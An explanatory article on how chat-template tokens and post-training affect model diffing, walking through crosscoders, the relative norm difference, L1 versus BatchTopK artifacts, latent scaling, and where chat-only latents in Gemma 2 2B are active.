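# Chat-Template Tokens and the Features Added by Chat Training

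## How a chat model reads a conversation, and how it is compared with its base model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. They first train a network to predict a very large body of documents, which produces a base model. They then train it further, on example conversations and on judgements of its answers, until it responds to users as an assistant. This second stage is called post-training, and it produces a chat model. The two models have the same architecture and vocabulary, and the developers of many open model families release both, so anyone can compare them and look for what post-training changed. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, call this work model diffing.

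Before a chat model receives a conversation, software converts each message into a fixed format, the chat template, which adds tokens that mark whose turn it is and where a turn ends. These tokens have no subject matter of their own. They appeared in every conversation used in the chat model's post-training but rarely or never in the base model's training data, which complicates any comparison between the two models.

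### The chat template, token by token

Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, most of which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3, the model family Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*. A few of the tokens in a vocabulary are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved entries that have a structural meaning but no linguistic one.

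*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the template of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with an exchange in which the user types "Hi" and the model answers "Hello". The table describes the special tokens of two formats in words. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* document these formats.

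| Position | Gemma 2 | Kind | Llama 3 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beginning-of-sequence marker | template | beginning-of-text marker | template |
| 2 | start-of-turn marker | template | header-start marker | template |
| 3 | "user" | template (role) | "user" | template (role) |
| 4 | line break | template | header-end marker | template |
| 5 | "Hi" | content | double line break | template |
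| 6 | end-of-turn marker | template, post-instruction | "Hi" | content |
| 7 | line break | template, post-instruction | end-of-turn marker | template, post-instruction |
| 8 | start-of-turn marker | post-instruction, assistant header | header-start marker | post-instruction, assistant header |
| 9 | "model" (role) | post-instruction, assistant header | "assistant" (role) | post-instruction, assistant header |
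| 10 | line break | post-instruction, assistant header | header-end marker | post-instruction, assistant header |
| 11 | "Hello" | content | double line break | post-instruction, assistant header |
| 12 | end-of-turn marker | template | "Hello" | content |
| 13 | line break | template | end-of-turn marker | template |

Content tokens are the tokens of what the user and the assistant write, which in this example is one token each. Template tokens are all the others, eleven of the thirteen in both formats. Their share is this high because the exchange is very short. A request of 100 tokens and a reply of 300 would also come with eleven template tokens, less than 3 percent of the total.

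The post-instruction tokens are the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 both have five. The last three in Gemma 2 and the last four in Llama 3 form the assistant header, which marks the start of the assistant's turn. Software appends all five before the model generates anything, so they are the same for every request. Meta states that a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the assistant header, and that the model needs it to start its answer. The model itself generates the end-of-turn marker after "Hello", and generation stops there.

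Role names such as "user" and "assistant" are ordinary words in the vocabulary, unlike the special markers around them. *Breaking the Block* (2025), a paper on interpretability tools for chat models, gives the Llama token IDs as 882 for "user" and 78,191 for "assistant", while the header and end-of-turn markers have IDs above 128,000. A base model has therefore seen "user" and line breaks many times in ordinary text. Only the markers and the template's particular arrangement of the familiar tokens are new to it.

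Chat templates follow no common standard. OpenAI's Chat Markup Language was an early attempt at one, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses it, with one marker to open a turn and another to close it. Llama 3 allows an optional system message, a block of standing instructions with its own header before the user's first turn. Gemma 2 has no system role, and Google advises developers to put such instructions in the user's message. Formats also change between model generations. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new turn markers, a system role, and additional special tokens for reasoning and tool use, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists new names for Llama 4's header and end-of-turn markers. Results measured on Gemma 2's template tokens may therefore not hold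 for other formats.

### Activations, and what a position can hold

The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma 2 2B, the small model on which Minder and colleagues ran their main experiments. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. The activation at a given position and layer is the vector at that point, which has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

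Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position collect information from itself and earlier positions. Position 8, for example, can draw only on positions 1 to 8. The model is trained to predict the next token, and access to later positions would reveal that token. Minder and colleagues reflect this restriction in their notation by writing h(x) for the activation at the last token of a string x. They treat each token of a conversation as the end of a string that contains everything up to that point.

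In the request "How do I kill a Python process?", the activation on "kill" can't depend on the words after it, so it would be the same if the sentence went on to name a person. The activation on the question mark can reflect the whole request, and the end-of-turn marker that follows is the first token whose activation can also reflect that the request is complete. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last token of the assistant header.

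The first four tokens of a Gemma 2 conversation are template tokens that never vary, so under the same constraint their activations never vary either, whatever the user asks. The start-of-turn marker at position 8 is the same token as the one at position 2, but its activation differs between conversations because a message comes before it. A position can hold information about the text before it, but what it actually takes from that text depends on what the model has learned to collect there.

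### From base model to chat model

A base model continues text. It has no prompt format, as Hugging Face notes of the Llama 3 base models. The user supplies the beginning of a document, and the model continues it until it produces an end marker or reaches the limit of its input window. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in a quiz.

Post-training turns this into a tendency to answer. Hugging Face reports that Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 3 on more than 10 million human-annotated samples, using a combination of four methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good example answers. In rejection sampling, it generates several candidates and trains on the best. The other two methods, PPO and DPO, adjust the model towards answers that score well or that people prefer. All four change the network's weights but not the number of layers or the size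 of the activation vectors, so the activation at layer 13 of a chat model has an obvious counterpart at layer 13 of its base model.

*Gemma* (2024), the technical report on the first Gemma models, describes control tokens reserved in the vocabulary for the chat template and a formatter applied to all instruction-tuning examples, in training and in use. According to the report, a chat model can produce coherent text without the formatter, but such input is unlike anything in its post-training, and the output will very likely be worse.

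Chat markers get their meaning from post-training, because the base model has rarely or never seen them. Outsiders usually can't be more precise than "rarely or never", since developers seldom publish the training documents. Meta's format for the Llama 3 base model is a beginning-of-text marker followed by plain text, with no headers or end-of-turn markers. If a token never occurs in the training documents, the network never receives it as input and so cannot learn what should follow it. Consistent with this, Google tells developers who want to fine-tune the pretrained Gemma models on their own data that they may choose any scheme of control tokens, provided they use the same one in training and in use.

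Running the same templated conversation through both models therefore gives the base model input that it may handle badly, and some researchers try to reduce this problem. When Minder and colleagues extended their work from Gemma to Llama, they found that some of Llama's template tokens had very different starting vectors, and they replaced these with ordinary tokens. They used a double line break for the header-start marker and a row of four hash signs for both the header-end and end-of-turn markers.

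### Sparse dictionaries and the crosscoder

Subtracting one model's activation from the other's would show that the models differ at a position, but it would reveal little about what the difference means. Single entries in a list of 2,304 numbers seldom correspond to anything a person could name. The superposition hypothesis, a widely used working assumption, holds that networks represent many more concepts than they have numbers per activation. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the directions can overlap without much confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at each token.

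Researchers try to recover those directions with a sparse dictionary. They train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a large collection of activations. It learns a long list of directions and expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a strength. Each dictionary element, called a latent, consists of a direction and a rule that gives its strength at each token. The word "feature" is better kept for the concept that the latent is taken to represent, because the match between the two is a hypothesis, which researchers usually test by looking at the tokens on which the latent is strong. Because a latent has a separate strength at each token, they can also count how often it is active in different parts of a conversation.

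Two models are awkward to compare using separate dictionaries, because latents with the same index need not correspond and matching them afterwards is partly guesswork. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary on both models at once.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024). They first used it within a single model, where a concept that persists through many layers would otherwise appear as a separate latent in each one. They then noted that it also works across models, and tried it with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They asked readers to treat the note like results from a lab meeting, without the rigour of their full papers. Others have since used the method, for instance to track features across snapshots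 of pre-training in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

In the version that compares a base model with its chat model, the procedure starts by running the same string x through both and recording the two activations, h_base(x) and h_chat(x), at the same layer and the same token. An encoder reads both and computes one strength for each latent j:

```
f_j(x) = ReLU( e_j,base · h_base(x)  +  e_j,chat · h_chat(x)  +  b_j )
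```

Here e_j,base and e_j,chat are learned vectors, b_j is a learned constant, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero, so a latent is either inactive or active with a positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same strengths but with different directions:

```
reconstruction of h_base(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,base  +  b_base
reconstruction of h_chat(x) = Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,chat  +  b_chat
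```

Each latent has two directions, d_base and d_chat, and one strength f_j(x) that both models share. The last terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts the learned quantities so that both reconstructions are close to the real activations while only a few latents are active at each token.

There are two common ways to enforce that scarcity. Lindsey and colleagues add an L1 penalty for each latent, equal to its strength multiplied by the summed lengths of its directions. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest strengths in a batch of n tokens, again weighted by the lengths of the directions, and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each type on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents, about 100 of which are active per token.

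A crosscoder gives each latent the same strength in both models, so a latent cannot be active in the chat model and inactive in the base model at the same token. Any difference between the models that the crosscoder captures must appear in the latent's two directions. If d_base has zero length, the latent contributes only to the chat model's reconstruction, however strong it is.

### The relative norm difference

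The relative norm difference turns this observation into a number. Writing ‖d‖ for the length (or norm) of a direction, Minder and colleagues define it for each latent, following Lindsey and colleagues, as

```
Δ = ½ · ( 1 + ( ‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖ ) / max( ‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖ ) )
```

The value ranges from 0, when the chat model's direction has length zero, to 1, when the base model's does. Three latents with made-up lengths illustrate this.

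| ‖d_base‖ | ‖d_chat‖ | Calculation | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | ½ · (1 + 0.10/1.00) | 0.55 | shared |
| 0.06 | 1.20 | ½ · (1 + 1.14/1.20) | 0.975 | chat-only |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | ½ · (1 − 0.72/0.80) | 0.05 | base-only |

Minder and colleagues class a latent as base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it scores from 0.9 to 1.0. Latents that score in the gaps belong to no class. For example, a latent whose direction has length 0.5 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model scores 0.75, which is too high to count as shared, but the concept is clearly present in the base model.

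A chat-only latent may still have a base-model direction up to a fifth as long as its chat-model direction. When the chat direction is the longer of the two, the score is one minus half the ratio ‖d_base‖/‖d_chat‖, so the 0.9 cut-off corresponds to a ratio of one fifth. The measure also ignores angles, so two directions of equal length score 0.5 even if they point in unrelated ways, and the latent would count as shared although the two models use it differently. A base direction can also shrink to zero because of how the crosscoder is trained, so Minder and colleagues add tests to filter out false chat-only latents.

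Once each latent has a class and a strength at each token, we can see where in a conversation the features added by chat training are active. They might be active on the words of a request that call for a particular kind of answer, or mainly on template tokens, which are nearly the same in every conversation. If they are active mainly on template tokens, is that because the markers are new or because the tokens come just before the reply? And how much could we learn from activity at those positions about where post-training stores assistant behaviour, including the decision to refuse?

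## How chat-specific latents are found and assigned to token positions

Counting where the chat model's new features are active requires a list of latents specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found that the relative norm difference does not reliably identify them, because most of the latents it marks as chat-only in the original type of crosscoder correspond to something the base model also has. They changed how they trained the crosscoder, checked each latent against the base model's activations, and then looked at token positions.

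### Two crosscoders on the same activations

Minder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) ran the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same text and recorded both models' activations at layer 13 of 26. The text was 100 million tokens of web pages from FineWeb and 100 million tokens from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Only the chat half contains Gemma's turn markers. Gemma did not write the replies in those chats, so they differ somewhat from what the chat model would produce.

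They then trained the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on these activations, adjusting the L1 penalty until both had about the same number of active latents per token on held-out text (101 and 99.5). The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed the activations slightly better, explaining about 88 percent of their variance, compared with about 84 percent for the L1 crosscoder.

| Class | Relative norm difference | L1 latents | BatchTopK latents |
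|---|---|---|---|
| base-only | 0.0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| chat-only | 0.9 to 1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

The L1 crosscoder has almost 24 times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder, although the models, layer and text are the same. If the larger number were right, post-training would have added thousands of new features at this layer.

### How an L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

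Minder and colleagues identify two effects of the L1 penalty, complete shrinkage and latent decoupling, that can make a concept present in both models look as if it exists only in the chat model.

Complete shrinkage happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The L1 penalty grows with the length of each direction, so training keeps a direction only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. As a made-up example, suppose a concept contributes 0.30 to the chat model's activation and 0.10 to the base model's, and the loss is simplified to half the squared error plus 0.12 per unit of contribution.

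- In the base model, reproducing the contribution in full would remove 0.005 from the error and add 0.012 to the penalty. Training therefore shortens the base direction to zero.
- In the chat model, reproducing the contribution in full would remove 0.045 and add 0.036. The direction survives, although training shortens it too.

The latent ends up with a relative norm difference of 1.0, although the true contributions would give 0.83, which is too low to count as chat-only. The base model's activation still contains the concept, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

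Latent decoupling doesn't require any difference in size. Take a concept that has the same direction in both models and is active on the same tokens with strength α. One shared latent can represent it, at a penalty of

```
α · ( ‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖ )
```

A pair of latents can also represent it, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. Both have strength α, and their combined penalty is

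```
α · ( ‖d_base‖ + 0 )  +  α · ( 0 + ‖d_chat‖ )
```

The two expressions are equal, as are the reconstructions, so the loss does not favour the shared latent over the pair. If training produces the pair, one of its latents counts as chat-only under the relative norm difference.

When the two models use a concept on overlapping but not identical sets of tokens, an easily interpreted dictionary would have three latents for it: one for tokens where both models use it, one for tokens where only the chat model does, and one for tokens where only the base model does. The L1 crosscoder reaches the same loss with two latents, which leaves room in the dictionary for another latent.

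In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat direction and a base-only latent's base direction were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were mainly active in different contexts. They take this to mean that the two models sometimes encode a concept in the same way but use it in different places. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no chat-only latent with such a close match among the latents that score below 0.6.

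### Latent scaling

To test individual latents, Minder and colleagues use a method they call latent scaling. It sets aside the base-model direction that the crosscoder learned and measures how well the latent's chat-model direction would describe the base model's activations. For latent j, they look for the one number β that brings the latent's contribution as close as possible to a target vector y at every token:

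```
β_j = the value of β that minimises  Σ_i ‖ β · f_j(x_i) · d_j,chat − y_i ‖²
```

This is a least-squares problem with a single unknown, so it has an exact solution:

```
β_j = Σ_i f_j(x_i) · ( y_i · d_j,chat )  /  ( ‖d_j,chat‖² · Σ_i f_j(x_i)² )
```

The numerator adds up how far the target points along the latent's direction at each token, weighted by the latent's activation there. Tokens where the latent is inactive add nothing to the numerator or denominator, so β depends only on tokens where the latent is active.

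A simplified case makes the formula easier to read. Suppose that the latent's strength is always 0 or 1, that its direction has length 1, and that the target either contains the concept at a fixed strength α or doesn't contain it. The formula then reduces to

```
β = α · P( concept present in the target | latent active )
```

β is the strength of the concept times the probability that it is present when the latent is active. Minder and colleagues calculate β for the base model and for the chat model and divide the first by the second. The table shows this ratio for three latents, using made-up numbers.

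| Assumed latent | β in the chat model | β in the base model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model almost never has the concept | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 | 0.04 |
| The base model has it at fewer tokens | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 | 0.47 |
| The base model has it slightly weaker | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 8 × 0.90 = 7.2 | 0.76 |

A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept at those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Values in between are ambiguous, because a base model that has the concept at full strength on 45 percent of the tokens gets the same β as one that has it at less than half strength on all of them.

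The ratio detects a different problem depending on its target. To detect complete shrinkage, Minder and colleagues calculate an error ratio, whose target is the activation minus the contributions of all other latents, because a concept whose base direction has shrunk to zero remains there. To detect latent decoupling, they calculate a reconstruction ratio, whose target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation, because a concept that other latents rebuild on the base side appears there. They calculated both on 50 million tokens and call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second cut-off is looser because latents overlap, so even a latent for something entirely new will usually have a reconstruction ratio above zero.

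Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed. Their error ratios went up to about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios fell in the range typical of shared latents. In the summary of their counts, Minder and colleagues treat a chat-only latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6, which made 2,132 of the 3,176 L1 latents false (67.1 percent), compared with one of the 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. This limit is more lenient than the definition of a chat-specific latent, so some latents are neither false nor chat-specific, such as an L1 latent they discuss in detail, which has a reconstruction ratio of 0.59.

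Relative norm difference is also a poor way to rank the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues list five interpretable L1 latents, and the four that pass both cut-offs rank between 2,558th and 3,143rd out of 3,176.

### Why BatchTopK gives fewer but better latents

BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a direction, so it creates no pressure to shorten a base direction that helps with reconstruction. It also limits the number of active latents to roughly 100 per token. Splitting a shared concept into a base-only and a chat-only latent uses two of these instead of one, whereas the same split does not increase the L1 penalty.

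The relative norm difference is therefore much more informative in this crosscoder. Minder and colleagues report that it has a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Between 49.5 and 98.3 percent of the latents that the L1 crosscoders marked as specific to the fine-tuned model were wrongly marked, compared with at most 13.4 percent for BatchTopK.

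The 134 latents are still unlikely to be a complete list of what post-training added at layer 13. BatchTopK selects latents by their strength weighted by both directions together, which favours shared concepts. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, taking precedence over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. They tried selecting latents separately for each model to remove this bias. That produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more latents that passed the tests.

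The 0.9 cut-off for chat-only latents divides a continuous range of scores and excludes some candidates. Minder and colleagues found 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2 in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Since only 134 BatchTopK latents score 0.9 or more, at least 167 of those 301 are not classed as chat-only, although the base model shows little sign of them. The highest-scoring chat-only latent reaches only 0.953, so its base direction is still about 9 percent as long as its chat direction.

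### Where the chat-only latents are active

A latent is active on a token when its strength there is above zero. Its template share is the percentage of the tokens it is active on that are template tokens. For example, a latent that is active on 200 tokens in a sample, 120 of them template tokens, has a template share of 60 percent.

Minder and colleagues report that 40 percent of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, or about 54 of 134, are predominantly active on template tokens, meaning that more than half of each latent's activations fall on those tokens. This figure does not apply to the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which are falsely identified as chat-only.

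They also found that, in both crosscoders, most latents with low error and reconstruction ratios are active mainly on template tokens. The more clearly a latent passes the test for being specific to the chat model, the more likely it is to be active mainly on template tokens.

They list the ratios and template share of 15 interpretable latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, and these figures show the same pattern. The table below sorts the latents by reconstruction ratio into three groups of five and gives the average template share of each group.

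| Group | Reconstruction ratios | Average template share |
|---|---|---|
| Five lowest | 0.06 to 0.18 | 70% |
| Middle five | 0.20 to 0.25 | 39% |
| Five highest | 0.26 to 0.43 | 35% |

The two latents with the lowest ratios have template shares of 96.6 and 93.3 percent. In the L1 list, the four latents that pass the cut-offs have shares between 72 and 93.3 percent, and the one that fails has 20.2 percent. Minder and colleagues chose these latents because they could interpret them, so the lists are not random samples and the averages are only illustrative.

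Part of this relationship may come from the test itself. Latent scaling considers only the tokens on which a latent is active. If those are mostly turn markers, the test compares the two models mostly on tokens that were rare or absent in the base model's training data. The base model could represent a request for a summary on the word "summarise" but not on the end-of-turn marker. A chat model that carried the same concept over to the marker would then produce a latent with a very low ratio. The ratio can't distinguish a new concept from an existing one that now appears at a new position, so "chat-specific" is best understood as describing a concept at particular tokens.

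Some indirect evidence also comes from a crosscoder trained without the template. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an L1 crosscoder on the same two models and layer, but formatted the chats as plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". Minder and colleagues report that 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6 percent) are chat-only, compared with 4.3 percent for their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest it may have learned fewer because its training data lacked the template and its dictionary was smaller. Nobody has separated these two causes, and the web text was also different. Since L1 crosscoders produce many false chat-only latents, the gap between the two percentages may have little to do with real features.

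### The missing baseline

A template share of 50 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how common template tokens are in the data. Minder and colleagues report no baseline and do not state which data they used to compute the shares.

To calculate a simple baseline, suppose that every chat has 100 tokens, 10 of them template tokens, and that half of the corpus's tokens are web text with no template tokens. Template tokens then make up 5 percent of the corpus, so a latent that was equally likely to be active on any token would have a template share of 5 percent. A latent that was active only in chats, but evenly across them, would have a share of 10 percent.

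A share above 50 percent is very high compared with either figure. If template tokens make up 5 percent of the data and a latent has a share of 50 percent, a template token is 19 times as likely to activate it as a non-template token. If they make up 10 percent, the factor is 9. It is smaller for very short chats, where template tokens make up more of the text, as the last row of the table shows.

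| Assumed data | Template tokens as a share of all tokens | How much more likely a latent with a 50% share is to be active on a template token than on another token |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token chats and an equal amount of web text | 5% | 19 times |
| 100-token chats only | 10% | 9 times |
| 25-token chats only | 40% | 1.5 times |

Minder and colleagues trained on long stretches of web text and real conversations, which makes the third case implausible for their data as a whole. The 40 percent finding therefore probably reflects a real concentration, but its size is unknown. The baseline also matters for latents below the 50 percent cut. The lowest template share among the 15 interpretable latents is 16 percent. If template tokens make up 5 percent of the data, that latent is still 3.6 times as likely to be active on a template token as on another token, even though it is counted among the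 latents mainly active elsewhere.

The shared latents would be a more informative baseline. If 2 percent of them had a template share above 50 percent, compared with 40 percent of chat-only latents, features added by chat training would be unusually concentrated on the template. If 30 percent of them did, most of the concentration would be a property of the models or of the dictionary in general. The comparison would also need to account for how often latents are active, because Minder and colleagues found that chat-only and base-only latents are often active on more tokens than shared ones, and template tokens are among the most frequent tokens in any set of chats.

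### What the count leaves out

The template share counts activations without weighting them by strength. Consider a latent with a strength of 60 on each of 5 template tokens and a strength of 3 on each of 15 content tokens. Its template share is 25 percent, but template tokens account for 87 percent of its total strength, so most of its contribution to the chat model's activations occurs there. A real example is latent 62019, which responds to false statements by the user. Minder and colleagues write that it is active mostly on template tokens, yet its template share is 47.51 percent, below the cutoff.

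The 50 percent cutoff is a natural choice, but several latents are close to it. Five of the 15 interpretable latents have a share above 50 percent, and three more have shares of 47.5, 48.0 and 49.7 percent. Lowering the cutoff to 45 percent would raise the count to eight, and raising it to 60 percent would reduce the count to three. If the other chat-only latents are spread in a similar way, a small change in the cutoff could shift the 40 percent figure considerably.

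Template share also depends on the length of the messages. Suppose a latent becomes active when a certain kind of request becomes recognisable and stays active until the reply begins. Gemma 2 has five post-instruction tokens, so if the request becomes recognisable four one-token words before its end, the latent is active on four content tokens and five template tokens, a share of 56 percent. If it becomes recognisable six such words before the end, the share is 45 percent. The latent does the same thing in both cases, but it counts as predominantly active on template tokens only in the first.

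Sixty percent of the chat-only latents, about 80 of them, fall below the cut. The ones that Minder and colleagues list below 50 percent have shares between 16 and 49.7 percent, so many of these 80 may be active on template tokens fairly often. Others may respond mainly to the words of the request. The finding is compatible with a large amount of chat-specific activity on content tokens, and it is not evidence that post-training changed little else.

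The measure also treats all template tokens alike. A latent active on the fixed tokens before the user's first word carries no information about the request. One active on the post-instruction tokens could influence the reply, but the end-of-turn marker comes after the reply is written. The latent with the highest template share in the BatchTopK list, 96.6 percent, is active after the model has refused a request, so it could affect only what the model writes in later turns.

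## What the latents active on template tokens respond to

Latent 38009 is active almost entirely on template tokens, but it responds to a refusal in the model's previous reply. Other latents might be active on template tokens only because the tokens are there. The finding that 40 percent of chat-only latents are predominantly active on template tokens could therefore mean either that chat training taught the model to recognise its new format, or that it taught the model to represent something about the conversation at those positions.

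### Template detectors and request latents

A template detector is a latent whose activation strength depends only on which template token the model is processing. A request latent's activation strength depends on what the user asked, even if the latent is active mostly on template tokens.

Latent 1377 in a dictionary for layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B appears to be a template detector. In a label on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, GPT-5 describes it as responding to markers at the end of a conversational turn. It is active on 0.209 percent of tokens, and its direction makes line breaks, "ChatGPT" and words for "chat" in several languages more likely as the next token. The label is hard to check because Neuronpedia lists no text that activates the latent. A second model gave it a vaguer label about conversation and greetings. Latents of this general type are common. A note in Transformer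 Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, calls many latents "boring" because they track syntax or the particular tokens in which a model expresses a decision.

Template share cannot separate the two kinds, and neither can other measures of how concentrated a latent is on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports how much of a latent's total activation comes from the 30 tokens on which it is strongest on average. Depending on the model, layer and data, 30 to 78 percent of the top-ranked candidates for "reasoning" latents got more than half of their activation from those tokens. This is a good reason to distrust a label such as "reasoning". But a request latent that is active almost entirely on Gemma 2's template would also score very high, because that template contains only six different tokens.

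A better test of whether a latent detects the template is to keep the template the same and change the request. Gemma 2's format puts the same template tokens around every single-turn request, so a template detector should reach about the same peak activation whatever the user asks. A latent that is zero on every token of some single-turn prompt cannot be a template detector, because that prompt contains the template.

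### The examined latents

Minder and colleagues interpreted latents by hand. For each one, they collected text from five ranges of activation strength, from barely active to close to the maximum, and formed a hypothesis about what the latent responds to. They then wrote prompts to confirm or refine the hypothesis. The table lists 11 of the 15 latents they describe from the BatchTopK crosscoder. The other four concern refusal.

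| Latent | Template share | Responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 38009 | 96.6% | the model having just refused |
| 4622 | 93.3% | requests for detailed information |
| 50586 | 68.3% | jokes or humorous content that has just ended |
| 54087 | 58.7% | requests to rewrite or paraphrase |
| 10925 | 49.7% | requests for a summary |
| 62019 | 47.5% | false information from the user |
| 69447 | 39.8% | the length of reply requested, most strongly a paragraph |
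| 6583 | 38.7% | questions that need information the model cannot access |
| 2138 | 27.5% | questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences |
| 58070 | 24.8% | requests with missing information |
| 14350 | 16.0% | false information from the user |

The description of latent 38009 concerns the model's own reply, and nearly all the others concern the user's message. None describes a template detector. For several latents, Minder and colleagues also give pairs of similar prompts and the latent's highest strength on any token of each prompt. The strengths for latent 14350 come from *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), a post by three of the same researchers.

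| Latent | Prompt | Highest strength | Similar prompt | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4622 | a detailed apple cake recipe | 82.2 | a one-sentence apple cake recipe | 0.0 |
| 10925 | summarise a passage | 100.6 | critique the same passage | 16.7 |
| 6583 | what the current gold price is | 52.4 | what determines the current gold price | 0.0 |
| 2138 | when "you" were scared | 57.1 | when people are scared | 15.7 |
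| 14350 | the Eiffel Tower is in Texas | 48.0 | the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 0.0 |

The zeros show that latents 4622, 6583 and 14350 are not template detectors. Latents 10925 and 2138 are active on both prompts in their pairs, but several times more strongly on one, even though the template is identical. The evidence for the remaining latents in the first table is their written descriptions.

The pairs also make it unlikely that the latents respond to single words. Both gold-price questions contain the words "current Gold price", but latent 6583 is active on only one of them. Its activation is zero on a question about who the Giants are and 46.4 on a question about how they played yesterday. In each active case, the answer depends on recent events.

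Latent 4622 activates more strongly when the user asks for more detail or length. It reaches 82.2 for a detailed recipe, 80.6 for a lengthy one, 19.9 for a "super short" one and zero for a single sentence. It also seems to become active almost exclusively after the message has ended. If it is active on all five post-instruction tokens after a request for detail, its template share of 93.3 percent implies only about one active content token in every three such requests. In the recipe prompt, "detailed" is the fourth word and five more words follow it, so the model could represent the demand for detail from that word onwards.

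A latent that becomes active just before the reply could represent either what the user asked for or the kind of reply the model is about to write. The recipe prompts cannot separate these possibilities, because a request for detail normally gets a long reply. A prompt that asks for detail but requires a one-word answer would separate them. The same ambiguity affects latent 69447, whose description is about reply length.

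### The same concept at different positions

Latents 14350 and 62019 both respond to false information from the user. Template tokens make up 16.0 percent of the tokens on which latent 14350 is active and 47.5 percent of those on which latent 62019 is active.

If both latents were active on all five post-instruction tokens whenever a user stated something false, latent 14350 would need to be active on about 26 content tokens per message for template tokens to make up 16 percent of the tokens it is active on. Latent 62019 would need only five or six content tokens to reach its share. In the Eiffel Tower example, the statement becomes false only at the word "Texas", so very few content tokens could reflect its falsehood. Latent 14350 must therefore either stay active through long stretches of text in other messages or often switch off before the template begins. Either possibility would fit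 latent 14350 marking the false statement where it occurs and latent 62019 still being active when the reply is about to start.

The crosscoder could have learned two latents because the chat model represents the falsehood in different directions at the two kinds of position. It could also have split one concept in two because of how it was trained. Comparing the two chat-model directions would help distinguish these explanations, since nearly parallel directions would suggest a split.

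Latent 62019 is more active on the template than latent 14350 and more specific to the chat model. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.22, compared with 0.33 for latent 14350, and it has the highest relative norm difference of all 134 chat-only latents. This fits the general pattern that latents more specific to the chat model have a higher template share.

Some concepts appear in both crosscoders, at very different template shares.

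| Concept | Lower template share | Higher template share |
|---|---|---|
| False information from the user | 14350 (BatchTopK), 16.0% | 62019 (BatchTopK), 47.5% |
| Information the model lacks | 6583 (BatchTopK), 38.7% | 57717 (L1), 93.3% |
| Personal questions to the model | 2138 (BatchTopK), 27.5% | 68066 (L1), 72.0% |

The two crosscoders were trained on the same activations, so a difference of this size in the last two rows comes either from how each dictionary divides up the activations or from descriptions too coarse to show that the latents differ. In either case, a template share describes one latent in one dictionary, so we can't conclude from latent 6583 alone that the chat model represents the limits of its knowledge mostly on content tokens.

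### Latents for different kinds of refusal

Four of the 15 latents (70149, 7736, 24613 and 20384) respond to messages that the model is likely to refuse or object to. One has a template share between 50 and 60 percent, one has 48 percent, and two have less than 45 percent. All four are less concentrated on the template than latent 38009, which becomes active only after a refusal.

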